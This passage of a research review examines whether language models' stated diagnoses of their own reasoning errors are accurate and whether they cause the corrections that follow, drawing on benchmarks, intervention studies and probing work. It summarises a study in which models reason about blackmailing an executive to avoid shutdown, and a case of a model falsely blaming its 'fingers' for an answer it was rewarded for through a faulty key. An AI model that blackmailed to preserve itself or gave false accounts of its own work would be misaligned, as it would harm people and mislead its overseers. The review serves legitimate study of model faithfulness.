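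In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) present DeltaBench, a human-labelled dataset of 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They divided each trace into sections, one per subtask, with about 16 sections per trace on average. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked the errors in each section, then explained and corrected them. The annotators also marked where the model reflected on its work and whether the reflection was effective.

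On average, about 67.8% of reflections were useless by this standard. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of effective reflections, and all three models did better in mathematics than in other subjects.

The 67.8% figure depends on what "effective" means. He et al. define an effective reflection as one that leads to the right answer, but they describe the labels as marking whether the reflection is correct. The remark about expanding (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1 would count as correct even though it did not lead to the right answer. The researchers also deliberately chose traces that were likely to contain errors, which probably raised the share of ineffective reflections. So 67.8% is a reasonable estimate of how often reflection failed to lead to the right answer in these traces, but it is not the share of false diagnoses.

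### What the counts can't separate

Suppose two models each write 100 wrong solutions and announce an error in every one. The first always identifies the faulty step but corrects only ten of the answers. The second blames a step at random, redoes the problem and happens to get ten right. Both models have corrected ten answers, and both could produce the same number of reflections, shifts and backtracks, but only the first model's diagnoses would be a reliable guide to its errors.

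DeltaBench has much of the information needed to tell such models apart, because it records both the errors and the reflections in each trace. But He and colleagues report the two separately. They don't say how often the earlier step that a model calls wrong in a reflection is one the annotators marked as wrong.

A fuller test would collect the sentences in which a model reports an error in its own reasoning. Annotators would mark the errors in the preceding steps without seeing those sentences, then compare each reported error with the errors they marked and with what the model went on to rewrite. The sample would have to include traces without errors, to measure false alarms, and repairs to intermediate steps would have to count even when the final answer stayed the same. None of these five studies did all of this, so their results don't establish how many reported errors are real, how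 often the model identifies the right step, or how often it changes the step it identified.

Finding out whether the diagnosis also produced the change would take an intervention.

### A model that blamed its typing

Evidence exists about what the model claimed, what it changed and the likely cause in one unusual failure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes the case. While working out the area of a triangle during training, the model reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It repeatedly noticed the discrepancy, returned to 24 and then wrote 48 again.

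The model attributed its wrong answer to a slip in its output. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", suggested that a demon had possessed it and finally blamed its fingers. In its final response, it again correctly derived 24 but gave the area as 48 cm². Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

The developers traced it to their own mistake. The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used in training listed 48, so the model had received a higher reward for the wrong answer. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with faulty keys like this one. To support this explanation, the researchers traced the answer back to a feature (a recurring pattern of activity inside the model) that promoted "48". The feature was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer.

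The model correctly located the error in its stated answer rather than in its calculation. But it was wrong to describe the error as accidental, because training on a faulty answer key had made 48 a likely answer. The trace contained no information about the faulty key, so the model could not have found the cause by rereading its steps more carefully.

The model's talk of typing may be a habit picked up from human writing, like the "brain fart" remarks that *Ring-Zero* describes. Anthropic found that another feature, linked to self-deprecating remarks about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the feature's activity doesn't show why the model chose that explanation.

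The correction also failed in a way that counts of changed answers would describe poorly. The model switched to the right answer several times and switched back each time. It had the right value and noticed the wrong one, but failed to make its final answer follow from its calculation.

This is a single, abridged transcript that the developer selected, and the behaviour is rare. Anthropic did not observe distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of findings on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports the behaviour in about 0.01% of that model's transcripts, a rate roughly 70% lower than for Opus 4.6.

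Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (2026) describes the model's self-correction in programming as sharper and more specific than that of earlier Claude models. Testers reported that earlier models would acknowledge a faulty pattern and then immediately repeat it, whereas the new model could work out which assumption was wrong and what to change. In one case, a subagent (a second copy of the model working on part of a task) returned incorrect information, and Mythos Preview identified why and fixed the underlying problem instead of just trying again. Anthropic offers these observations as illustrations rather than measurements.

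## Interventions that test whether the diagnosis drives the correction

Suppose a model has written 5 × 16 = 90 in the crate problem and then writes, accurately, "I made a mistake in step 1." It then reworks the problem from the question and gets 17 bags. It might have done the same after writing "I made a mistake in step 3", or after writing nothing. Testing whether the diagnosis drives the correction requires changing or removing that sentence and seeing whether the correction changes too.

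### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, proposed a score for how much a single step, which they define as a sentence, contributes to a model's answer. To test a sentence s that follows the text C, they cut the trace after s, append "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives to y*, the answer at the end of the full trace.

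They then alter s by adding or subtracting up to 3 from the numbers in it, which gives s′, and measure the probability again. (If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it.) They also repeat both measurements after altering the numbers in the earlier steps, which gives C′. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two absolute differences:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| ).

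The second difference is included because of redundancy. Suppose a model solves the crate problem correctly and then adds a check: "17 × 4 = 68, and 68 + 12 = 80." Even if the model uses the check, spoiling it has little effect on the answer while the correct solution remains above it. Invented probabilities for the answer 17 illustrate this.

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
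| Earlier steps intact | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The score is 0.22. A test that altered only the check would have found a difference of 0.04 and written it off.

Most steps score very low. In a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, steps on AIME problems averaged about 0.03, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. The paper's 2026 revision covers newer models with up to a trillion parameters, and reports low scores for over 30% of the steps in the largest, Kimi-K2.6. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps decorative. The cutoff for a low score is partly a matter of choice, but one of their experiments suggests that a model treats steps scoring below 0.03 much like steps scoring zero.

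About 12% of self-checks in the small Qwen model and 21% in a small Nemotron model scored below 0.005. In one example, the problem is to cut the corners off a 10-inch square to leave an octagon with equal sides. The model finds that each side is 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute," recalculates the length more accurately as 4.1421356, and rounds it to 4.14 again. The steps of this check scored below 0.005.

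Unsurprisingly, extra decimals made no difference while the original solution was intact. It is more informative that the check also had almost no effect when the earlier numbers were wrong, even though it contained the figure the model needed. This shows that a model can write out a check and not use it, which is a little different from writing out a diagnosis and not using it, because the octagon check contains no claim of a mistake.

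The researchers then tried to make models use the checks they had ignored. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over high-scoring steps, subtracted the average for steps scoring zero, and added the difference to the model's internal state while it processed an ignored check. In the paper's example, the model must find the smallest possible average of four different positive even integers, which is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5. When the researchers alter its earlier steps, the model answers 6 despite its self-check, but it answers 5 if they also add the difference.

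At the most effective layer, this steering restored the right answer in about half of such cases. That figure needs some caution because the researchers had selected cases in which the model was always wrong without steering, so any disturbance could only help. In a related test that also began with wrong answers, the steering signal restored the right answer 35–91% of the time, depending on the model and the problem set, compared with 21–77% for random signals of the same size. The better evidence comes from steering models to follow altered steps that they had been ignoring. On one problem set, this changed the Qwen model's answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random signal.

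### What changed numbers and early answers miss

The score was designed for reasoning steps in general, and it suits stated diagnoses less well. Random changes might turn "Wait, I made a mistake in step 1: 5 × 16 is 80, not 90" into "Wait, I made a mistake in step 3: 6 × 18 is 79, not 91," which alters the location, the calculation and the corrected value all at once. A high score would show that something in the sentence mattered, but not whether it was the diagnosis or the number 80. "I forgot to take out the bad apples" contains no digits, so it would be deleted instead of altered, and its score would measure the effect of a different intervention.

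Forcing the model to answer immediately is a bigger problem. If a diagnosis affects the answer, it does so mostly by leading the model to write something else, such as a new product, a second attempt, or a different method. A model that has to answer straight after "I made a mistake in step 1" can't write any of these. The diagnosis could then score close to zero and the recalculation after it close to one, even if the model would never have recalculated without the diagnosis.

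Making the earlier numbers in the context wrong also leaves the check referring to a calculation that is no longer in the trace, so a model could reasonably disregard the check. A low score may therefore reflect how the model handles a conflict that the experimenters created.

Finally, y* is whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, and the absolute values discard the direction of the effect, so the false alarm that turned 17 bags into 14 could get a high score. The True-Thinking Score measures how much the model uses a step, so it has to be combined with a separate check of accuracy.

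### Criticism that made little difference

Older studies vary the criticism a model receives and leave it free to continue. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used graph colouring, which means colouring a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 small graphs on its first attempt, then got up to 15 rounds of feedback.

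When a simple program checked each colouring and stopped at the first correct one, GPT-4 solved nearly 40% of the problems. The result did not differ significantly whether the program reported only that the colouring was wrong, named one faulty connection, or listed them all. GPT-4 also solved about 40% when it wrote the criticism itself and the program decided when to stop, and when it made 15 independent guesses with no criticism. The researchers concluded that the correctness and content of the criticism seemed largely irrelevant, and that GPT-4 benefited mostly from extra tries and a reliable check for correct answers.

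Without the program, the number of graphs that ended with a correct colouring fell to one in 100. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the runs but never recognised it as correct. In 39 of those runs, it objected to pairs of points that it wrongly described as connected and the same colour.

A follow-up paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), looked at these invented faults in more detail. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It usually picked two points that shared a colour and claimed a connection between them that wasn't in the graph. Such a diagnosis is easy to believe because it is right about the colours.

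The follow-up also added three tasks. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to stack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised. A reliable program checked every answer in the conditions below except the single attempt, which the researchers simply marked.

| Task | Single attempt | Told only that it was wrong | Told the first error | 15 fresh attempts |
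|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Stechly and colleagues call the differences between levels of feedback very small. That holds for three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld naming the error raised the score by 27 points, far too much to be chance with 100 problems. The feedback identified the first action that couldn't be carried out and explained why. Everything in the plan before that action is still usable, whereas a colouring has no order, and recolouring one point to satisfy one connection can easily break another. The older finding is therefore less general than it sounds, because the content of a diagnosis can matter a great deal when the task lets a model build on it.

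The 2023 study also tested false criticism, in which the program picked a sound connection and called it faulty. Stechly and colleagues counted the model as having followed the advice if the two points had different colours in its next answer. It followed 94% of the true complaints and 94% of the false ones, and the researchers concluded that it applied local fixes blindly. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two points in a false complaint already had different colours, so a model that left both alone would apparently have passed. To show that a false diagnosis redirects the repair, a study has to count what the model changed.

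### Replacing the feedback in code repair

Experiments on programming gave a clearer positive result. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), a model explained why a program had failed its tests, and a model then used that explanation to rewrite the program. Because the two stages were separate, the researchers could swap the explanation and leave everything else unchanged.

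"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" compared human explanations of errors in GPT-4's code with GPT-4's own. For each of 40 faulty programs GPT-4 had written, it collected two explanations from a group of 16 people and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from every explanation. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

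Since the same model made the repairs, the explanations must have caused the difference, but it is harder to say which aspect of them did. A quick review found obvious inaccuracies in 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations and in seven of the 80 human ones. If inaccurate explanations never led to a successful repair, GPT-4's accurate ones would have needed a success rate of 55.5% (33.3% / 0.6), and at that rate the human explanations would have reached about 51%. Accuracy could then explain nearly the whole gap. That assumption is extreme, however, because some programs probably get repaired whatever the explanation, which leaves room for other differences to matter. For example, people suggested large changes a little more often than GPT-4 and sometimes admitted to being unsure, which GPT-4 never did. They hardly ever supplied code that the model could copy.

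Explanations from a stronger model also helped. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-3.5 gained little or nothing from using its own explanations instead of writing more programs from scratch. With explanations from GPT-4, it did better than with either method. Evidently, the models could use good diagnoses but did not produce enough of them.

Later studies mostly agree, though few isolate the effect of what the diagnosis says. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gave agents in a simulated shop and a simulated science laboratory a second attempt, either guided by a critic model or with no critique, on the same budget. The guided attempts gained substantially more at every stage of training. The effect was smaller in mathematics. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding a self-critique before the revision raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.0% to 67.5% on AMC, another American school competition,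 and from 44.9% to 47.2% on olympiad problems. If the AMC set had its usual 40 problems, the gain on it was one problem. Writing a critique also gives a model more text to reason in, so part of the gain might remain even if the critique were wrong.

Comparing repairs after correct and incorrect diagnoses from the same system can also mislead, because cases that are easy to diagnose may be easy to repair. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), which repairs failures in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports successful repairs in 22.1% of correctly diagnosed cases and 10.5% of misdiagnosed ones. The study did not swap the diagnoses, so differences in difficulty between cases could explain the gap. Badly formatted answers, for instance, were the easiest type of error to diagnose and showed the largest gap. But the gap appeared within all four types of error, which makes a real effect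 more likely.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) swapped the critiques while keeping the problems and answers the same, but did so in training data. The three versions of the data used critiques that identified the actual error, critiques from unrelated problems, or one fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect. Models trained on them scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on GSM8K. The model had already scored 85.3% before this training, so a difference between the critiques would have been hard to detect on this test. The three kinds of critique would still be good conditions for an experiment on a model's own traces.

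### Resampling from a chosen sentence

When an experimenter replaces a sentence in a trace, the source of the replacement affects the result. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect by giving reasoning models a scenario set in a fictional company, where the model reads that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail an executive to prevent it. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed, among other things, doubt, a pause or an ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten or came from other traces. For the rest, the model itself wrote many possible next sentences, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

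The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the final decision. They often read oddly in context, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. QwQ's trouble with solutions that another model had begun suggests that the same might be true in mathematics. If it is, an experiment that pastes in "The mistake is in step 1" will underestimate the effect of a model's own diagnosis.

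Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write it again two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and only then compared outcomes. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. So a model can state a reason for an action that depends very little on that reason, and a correction could likewise depend very little on the stated diagnosis.

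They also found that influences outside the trace can affect whether a model signals an error. When a multiple-choice question came with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the reasoning they examined, which never mentioned the hint.

To see which later step a sentence affects, *Thought Anchors* (2025) offers a simple measure. Keep sentence i and sample many continuations, then resample sentence i and do the same. The effect of i on a later sentence j is

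P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i resampled),

where "appears" means that some sentence in the continuation is sufficiently similar to j. For error correction, the similarity test would need to be stricter. "5 × 16 = 80" and "5 × 16 = 90" are nearly the same sentence, and the whole repair lies in the digit that differs.

### Swapping the diagnosis

These methods can be combined into a direct test, starting from traces in which a model made an error and then announced an error without being asked. In the crate problem, for example, the model might reach 19.5 bags and blame step 2 when the error is in step 1. The experimenters cut the trace just before the diagnosis and continue it under five conditions.

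| Condition | What follows "78 / 4 = 19.5" |
|---|---|
| Own diagnosis | "Wait, I made a mistake in step 2." |
| Deletion | Nothing; the model continues freely |
| Neutral restart | "Wait, let me work through this again." |
| False diagnosis | "Wait, I made a mistake in step 3." |
| Correct diagnosis | "Wait, I made a mistake in step 1." |

The supplied sentences only name a step. Adding that 5 × 16 is 80 would give the model part of the solution, so the test would no longer be about location. If the model's own diagnosis includes a corrected value, that value must be removed, or the other sentences must include one too. Ideally, each sentence would come from the model's own samples at that point.

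The neutral restart is the most important comparison, because a model often succeeds on a second try by chance. Canale and Soulis replayed, without diagnosis or repair, three agent failures that had looked systematic, and the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. Tsui found that "Wait" on its own can also prompt a correction. Without a neutral condition, researchers would attribute both effects to the diagnosis.

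Let p(c) be the share of continuations under condition c that end in the right answer. The effect of the model's own diagnosis, over and above reconsidering, is

E_own = p(own) − p(neutral),

and p(correct) − p(false) measures how much it matters which step the sentence names.

The second outcome is where the model makes its changes. Let r_j(c) be the share of continuations that replace the value or the method in step j, whether or not they mention it. The effect of naming step j is then

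L_j = r_j(name j) − r_j(neutral).

Suppose the success rates are 62% with the model's own diagnosis, 60% with the neutral restart, 58% with a false diagnosis and 80% with a correct one. The model's own diagnosis adds only 2 points to a plain restart, so its content contributes little to the repairs. Without that comparison, the 62% could be mistaken for evidence that the model diagnoses its errors well. A false diagnosis lowers the restart's rate by only 2 points, so the model usually recovers even when it is given the wrong location. A correct diagnosis adds 20 points, which shows that the model can use an accurate location and that something is wrong with the diagnoses it writes.

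The obvious explanation is that most of them are inaccurate. If its own diagnoses worked just like the supplied ones, and a share a of them were accurate, the expected success rate would be

80a + 58(1 − a),

which equals 62 when a is about 18%. The experimenters can check this by marking the diagnoses. If half turned out to be accurate, the formula would predict 69%, and the shortfall would need another explanation. The model might phrase its diagnoses too vaguely, or be accurate mainly on problems where the location doesn't help. Comparing its accurate diagnoses with supplied ones on the same traces would narrow this down.

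The location measure could considerably change how these results are interpreted. If the model rewrote a sound step in 10% of neutral restarts but in 70% of continuations that falsely blame that step, the diagnosis would strongly affect where the model works but have almost no effect on whether it succeeds, perhaps because the rewritten step comes out the same and the model goes on to check the others. If the rate stayed at 10% after the false diagnosis, the diagnosis would have no effect on where the model works.

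A 2-point gap is also easy to overinterpret. With 500 independent continuations per condition, its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 8 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to be useful. The interval for the 20-point gap would be roughly 14 to 26 points, well above zero. Distinguishing a 2-point effect from zero would take close to 5,000 continuations per condition, and sampling many continuations of one trace is a poor substitute for sampling many traces.

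If even the correct diagnosis had reached only 60%, that wouldn't show that the model ignores diagnoses. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) uses a simple model of agents that revise their own instructions and tools. In that model, even a perfectly accurate diagnosis has no directed effect when the revision can't change the causes of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 was in a similar position when it kept writing 48 for 24.

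The test should also include traces without errors, where every diagnosis is false, because the 58% doesn't measure how often a false diagnosis ruins a correct answer. The risk seems real. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mao and others in which agents in six kinds of task damaged their verified work after being told it was faulty.

Even a complete set of results would leave one ambiguity about faithfulness. Suppose the model internally detects the wrong product in step 1, and this leads to both the sentence "I made a mistake in step 1" and the new calculation. The diagnosis would be faithful, since the stated mistake did lead to the revision, but removing the sentence would change nothing. The deletion condition gives a hint of this. If the model still goes straight to step 1 and replaces 90 with 80, whatever directs the repair was in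 place before the diagnosis. It might be an internal record of the error or the half bag, which the model can still see in the text and work back from.

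## What internal signals reveal about errors a model does not name

An internal record of an error could guide a repair even if the model does not name the error. Researchers look for such a record in hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model uses to represent each token.

### What a probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state h into a probability:

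p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b).

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. The model doesn't change. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it.

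The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong traces score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong trace scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every wrong trace above every right one gets 1.

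Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to detect errors from the hidden state at the last token of a trace. They used solutions to 100 mathematics problems for training and 200 others for testing. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without reasoning training, the probe distinguished wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. One problem asked for the weekly milk total from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe's estimated probability of an error was 0.93.

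Yuan and colleagues concluded that models detect their own errors internally and express confidence anyway. They then tried to use the signal by steering the model away from the probe's "error direction" as it wrote, picking the best of several traces with the probe, asking the model to review its work, and patching hidden states from correct traces into new attempts.

| Intervention | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B |
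|---|---|---|
| Mild steering | 53% → 56% | 60% → 60% |
| Strong steering | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe's choice among 12 traces, against a random choice | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Reviewing every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Reviewing only the wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replacing hidden states with those from a right trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blending the two in equal parts | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
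| Subtracting the error direction in the patching test | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

The paper calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal" and compares it to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but not cure it. The last row doesn't fit that description, though the gain may be small. The 7B model's rates in the patching test are consistent with 15 attempts, which would make 47% seven right answers instead of five. The drop to 0% is also weak evidence about the error signal, because mixing in hidden states from a different text can ruin a model's output regardless of what those states represent.

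### Likely failure or a particular mistake

The thermometer comparison explains the selection test less well. Picking the trace with the lowest error score requires only telling right traces from wrong ones, which the probe supposedly does very well, and involves no change inside the model. At least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% of the 3B model's problems and 91% of the 7B model's, but the probe's choice was right for only 62% and 70%. The most common answer was right for 75% with both models.

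A probe that mostly measures how hard a problem is could separate right traces from wrong ones across a mixed set of problems, because hard problems produce more wrong traces. But it would be little help in choosing among 12 attempts at the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues checked for this by sampling five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both, and wrong traces scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. The gap was similar in two other models and only 0.13 in a fourth. For the one reasoning model in the study, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, wrong traces scored 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues note that this model had only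 14 usable problems, so the test neither confirms nor rules out a signal specific to the trace. The model's reported AUROC of 0.85 therefore can't be taken as evidence that it detects its errors.

The timing also suggests that the signal is about difficulty. In a sample of 89 traces, a probe given only the first step scored 0.79, compared with 0.80 when given the full trace. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the model knows from the first step whether it will succeed. But the first step is often correct. In the milk problem, for example, the model multiplies 52 by 5 correctly and goes wrong only in step 2. A signal present during step 1 can't record a mistake the model makes later, though it could predict one.

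The labels recorded only whether a trace's final answer was wrong, so a trace in which the model made a mistake and corrected it got the same label as a flawless one. Unfinished traces may also have inflated the score. The paper lists a limit of 512 tokens for each solution. A trace that hit the limit would have no final answer and would presumably count as wrong, and a probe on its last token could easily detect that it had stopped mid-solution. This might explain why the 72B model solved only 33% of its problems, fewer than the 3B model, while its probe had the highest AUROC of all (0.98).

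The claim that models conceal their errors depends on a comparison with a classifier that was given only the text of the first step and scored 0.59. That classifier relies on word frequencies, so it can't check arithmetic or use the fact that a week has seven days. Its low score therefore doesn't show that the errors are hidden, and in the milk problem the mistake is plainly visible in the text.

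Probes can be trained on single steps instead. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model a problem, some correct steps, and then either a correct or a wrong next step. Probes on individual attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) classified the last step as correct or wrong with up to 85% accuracy. This is closer to detecting a particular mistake, because the problem and the earlier steps are the same in both versions. But the tested model wrote none of the steps. The correct ones came from the dataset's solutions and the wrong ones from GPT-4o, so differences in style may have helped the probes.

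### Calculating the right value without checking against it

A model can also compute the right value internally and still accept a wrong one in a written solution. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on word problems that add two single-digit numbers. To get a case right, a model had to reject a faulty solution and accept a correct version of it. The models got 61–99% of cases right when the error was only in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), but only 3–41% when the final answer repeated it ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). Yet all four models always produced the right sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

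The researchers traced the failure to the order in which the layers work. Certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers compare the digits of the two written numbers and respond when they match. A probe can read the correct sum mostly in higher layers, after this comparison. The check therefore tests only whether the two written numbers agree and can't tell whether the sum is right.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum is present, and added it back at layer 1. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Two of the other three models also improved markedly. Unlike the probe results, this shows that information already in the model can change its verdict if it is available in an early enough layer.

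The crate trace contains a repeated error of this kind. Step 1 gives 90 and step 2 starts from 90, so the two lines agree. The same mechanism might help explain why GPT-4 recovered from only 26% of planted errors when the wrong result appeared twice, although GPT-4 is a much larger model and nobody has traced its checks in this way. The mechanism may also be one reason why writing out a recalculation helps, since the early layers can compare the 80 with the 90 once "5 × 16 = 80" is in the trace.

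### What makes a model take an answer back

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked for the internal state that precedes a retraction. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tasks that models often get wrong, such as naming a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when questioned separately. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. The models then continued from their own answers.

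The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers on the first set of questions and 15% on the second, and the other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13% of theirs. When a model did retract an answer, the answer was usually wrong. This was true of about 90% of Llama's retractions on the first set.

Yang and Jia then trained probes on unrelated true and false answers and applied them to these cases. The probes were poor at telling which answers were wrong but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia call the signal the probes measure the model's momentary belief, and it often conflicted with the answers the model gave when questioned separately. The spread of the model's token probabilities predicted retraction barely better than chance, so this signal wasn't the same as general uncertainty.

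Steering showed that this state affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed Llama's hidden state at the end of an answer towards "incorrect", the model retracted 93% of its wrong answers on the first set, but it retracted right answers almost as often. Only 52% of its retractions were now justified, close to the share of answers that were wrong to begin with. Pushing towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. An announced error can therefore match the model's internal state and still be false, like "I forgot to take out the bad apples" after a sound solution.

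Yang and Jia ran a smaller test on mathematics. GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in 188 wrong solutions by Llama, and they steered Llama at that token and the nine before it. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right answer in 38% of cases, compared with 18% for steering in the opposite direction. The 18% is a useful baseline because every solution had failed without steering. In one problem, a download has to restart from the beginning, but Llama had written that only 60% was left. After steering, it added that the download starts over and recalculated from the full 200 GB.

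The experimenters chose where to steer in this test, so they supplied the location of the error. The result suggests that an internal error signal at the right place can produce an accurate correction, but not that models normally form such a signal there. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which retract far more often.

### An alarm without a location

These findings suggest how a model could correctly detect that something is wrong but misidentify the error. Suppose the hidden state carries a general signal that the solution is probably failing, with no information about which step is wrong. The signal makes the model more likely to write "Wait, I made a mistake in". To finish the sentence, the model guesses whatever location is most likely in that context, perhaps the latest step or an operation that people often get wrong. In the crate problem, this could produce "step 2, in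 the subtraction" when the error was the product in step 1.

This is a hypothesis, and the closest evidence comes from a different task, concept injection, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced. Researchers obtain a pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as "dust", and add it to a model's hidden states. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may inject a thought, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the injected pattern was random and represented no concept, the model still sometimes reported a thought and named a word for it. The paper suggests that the model may have detected the injection in such cases, even though it named a concept that was not injected.

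*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4–54% of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Wrong guesses also came earlier in the response than right ones. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, though partial access to the concept should have made them related. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly but not its content, and then makes up the content.

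The absence of false alarms makes the detection look more reliable than it is, because injections also make the model more likely to say yes to other questions. At one of the settings where detection worked best, an injection led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the detection rate, so the tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect. The experimenters had also switched off the model's reasoning mode.

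Researchers could test this hypothesis on reasoning traces. If it holds, the wrong locations should cluster on a few steps or operations wherever the real error lies, much as the wrong guesses cluster on "apple". If they tend to fall just after the real error instead, the model has some information about where it is, which matters for whether such a diagnosis counts as tracking the error.

### Words that someone else put in the output

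The concept-injection study also tested how models distinguish their own output from inserted text. The experimenters showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if the experimenters had injected the concept of bread into its hidden states while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the forced word, did not have this effect.

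The text was the same in each case, so if the model had judged the word only by rereading the conversation, injecting the concept before the word would have made no difference. The model's verdict evidently draws on a hidden state from before the word appeared. Its explanation was false, and it had no way to discover this, because the experimenters had injected the concept.

Planted errors may stand out to a model because they are unexpected as well as wrong. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read responses written by themselves and by one another. Every model made more confident predictions when it read its own text. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's earlier predictions. Planted digits are usually unlikely tokens, so a model may correct some of them in response to this signal.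 Natural errors of the same size would then be harder to notice.

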